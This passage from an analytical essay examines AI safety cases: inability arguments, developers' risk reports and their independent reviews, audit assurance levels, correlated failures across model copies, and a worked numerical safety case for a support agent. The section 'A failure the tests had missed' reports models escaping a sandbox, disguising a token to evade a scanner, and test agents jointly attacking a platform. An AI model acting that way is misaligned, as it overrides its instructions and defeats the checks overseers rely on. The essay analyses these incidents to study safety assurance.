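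Another reply is that some claims don't need a domain. If a model can't help someone make a biological weapon in any setting, nobody has to list the settings. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe these *inability arguments* as a new kind of argument in safety cases for frontier AI. They depend on how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability, and they no longer apply once a model has it.

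A developer can also create a domain by restricting what the model can do. An agent that can only read support tickets and change five account settings has a fairly clear domain, even if the same model could write software elsewhere. This meets most of Khlaaf's objection for that product, but the resulting certificate would cover only the product, because a failure rate needs a defined use. A claim that the model is unable to do something may apply to the model itself.

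### How developers argue now

The most detailed public arguments mostly express likelihood in words instead of rates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about *misalignment* (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) into eight main claims. It says, for example, that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and that any catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

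Uncertainty grows when we combine claims like these. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% to 5% chance of severe misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the mitigations would stop the harm. The chance that severe misalignment exists and the mitigations wouldn't stop the harm is then between 0.25% and 2.25%, before we consider whether the model would try to cause a catastrophe. A reader could reasonably accept both claims and still be unsure whether the total risk is acceptable.

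Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" rating: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. None of them alone gets a stronger rating than "unlikely". If each independently reduced the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, together they would reduce them by a factor of 81. But they probably all depend on researchers recognising misalignment when they see it. If a model can hide it in one kind of study, it may be able to hide it in the others.

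According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that serves as a safeguard relevant to chemical and biological weapons. A measurement of how often a gate misses failures doesn't cover periods when the gate isn't working properly.

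METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

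The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues' distinction is important. Low risk that comes from good safeguards may persist when the next model is more capable, but if risk is low because the model can't do much harm, each improvement in capability weakens the argument.

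The part of the report about AI that automates research already showed signs of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, had concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

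In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

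### A failure the tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what can happen when use moves beyond the tested domain. In limited internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured. Asked to post some results only on Slack, the model followed conflicting instructions that came with the task and published the results on GitHub. To do this, it spent an hour finding a hole in the *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to prevent this, whereas earlier models had given up.

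In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner no longer detected it. The model wrote openly that it did this to get around the scanner.

A gate that scores one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions, because each step may look harmless. Scoring single actions more accurately might not help. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can stop the session. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and turned the incidents into new evaluations.

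To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the set was too small to show that the miss rate is low. If there had been 20 serious failures and the monitor had caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The cases also came from the experience that led OpenAI to build the safeguards, so the monitor may do worse on new kinds of failure. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

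OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers need limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause. I think this is right for failures that a developer can reverse, but it is much less reassuring for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

### How much an audit can confirm

In most of these cases, outsiders have to trust the developer's account. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four *AI Assurance Levels* that describe how much an auditor's conclusions depend on this trust. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access to private information and assess the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

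They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two aren't yet feasible. An assurance level describes confidence in the audit, so an audit at the highest level could reliably establish that a system is dangerous. Assurance levels are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels, which refer to bands of failure rates.

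### Why copies of one model are not independent trials

A developer with a million copies of a model can collect a million results in an hour. If the inputs are independent draws from the operational profile and the copies don't influence each other, the results are good evidence about the model's failure rate. This is true even though the copies share the same weaknesses, because those weaknesses are part of what the developer wants to measure.

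Treating decisions as independent becomes a problem when something affects many copies of a model at once. Suppose 10,000 copies make a million decisions a day in total, and on one day in 1,000 a misleading message on a website they all use makes every decision fail. The average failure rate is one in 1,000. A 30-day test has a 97% chance of including no bad days, and the developer would then have 30 million decisions without a failure. Treating those decisions as independent gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in ten million, which is 10,000 times too low. For this kind of failure, the developer has run only 30 trials, one for each day, and can't rule out that nearly one day in ten is bad.

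Copies can also influence each other directly. In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test communicated with each other and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test that runs each agent alone can't measure the chance of a joint failure like this.

A million runs of one model provide only one example of what its training process produces. If the next model comes from a new training run, the developer has only that example from which to judge whether the process reliably produces safe models.

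### A safety case that combines both kinds of claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about safety. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to answer support tickets and change customers' account settings. The company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that wrong changes reach customers in fewer than one session in 10,000.

The company replays 200,000 randomly chosen past sessions on a copy of its systems, and 200 of them fail. A gate, with a threshold set beforehand on other data, stops 4,000 sessions, including 196 of the failures. The argument then looks like this:

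| Link | Evidence in the example | Data or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Permitted tasks, tools and languages; what counts as a wrong change | Judgement, with help from usage logs |
| Acceptable rate | One in 10,000 sessions | Judgement |
| Base failure rate | 200 failures in 200,000 sessions | Data, if the grading is accurate and use doesn't change |
| Gate | Four of the 200 failures missed | Data, under the same conditions |
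| Unfamiliar sessions | 0.5% of use, of which a monitor detects 99% | Partly data, but judgement for new kinds of session |
| Monitoring | People check 500 passed sessions a day | Data, but it arrives slowly |
| Expiry | A new test after any significant change | Judgement about which changes are significant |

The same test provides both kinds of claim. The gate gives each session a crude risk score, since about 5% of the sessions it stopped were failures, compared with one in 49,000 of those it passed. For the whole deployment, four failures in 200,000 sessions give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 22,000.

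If the monitor misses 1% of the unfamiliar sessions and the agent fails in every one it misses, that adds another failure per 20,000 sessions. The total is then just under one in 10,000, so the company can make its claim. But more than half of this total comes from an assumption about sessions unlike any in the test, and the 95% confidence doesn't apply to that part. If the monitor caught only 90% of the unfamiliar sessions, the total would be about one in 1,800.

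The margin is also sensitive to errors by the grader and the human reviewers. If the grader missed a random fifth of the failures, the total would rise to about one in 9,300, and the claim would fail. If reviewers approved 5% of the failures the gate sends them, about ten more would get through, more than the gate missed.

Monitoring can reveal some of these mistakes after release, but only slowly. If an unnoticed change raised the rate of failures that get through from one in 50,000 to one in 5,000, people would have to check about 15,000 passed sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 500 sessions a day, this would take a month. If the agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, about 600 wrong changes would have reached customers by then. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner, if customers notice.

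This structure doesn't work for catastrophes. A test of 200,000 sessions with no catastrophe only shows that the rate is below about one in 67,000, which is far too weak a bound. The company would need a different argument, such as proving that the agent's permissions make the harm impossible, or showing that the model lacks the necessary abilities. The argument from permissions is stronger where it is available, because it doesn't weaken as the model improves.

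The safety case also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. In the example, a new model, tool or gate threshold would invalidate the measured rates, and so would a large change in the kinds of ticket customers send. The company may not know that the model has changed, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many AI applications depend on a model that another company controls and can update without notice. A practical first step would be a contract that lets the company keep using the version it tested until it has finished testing the next one.
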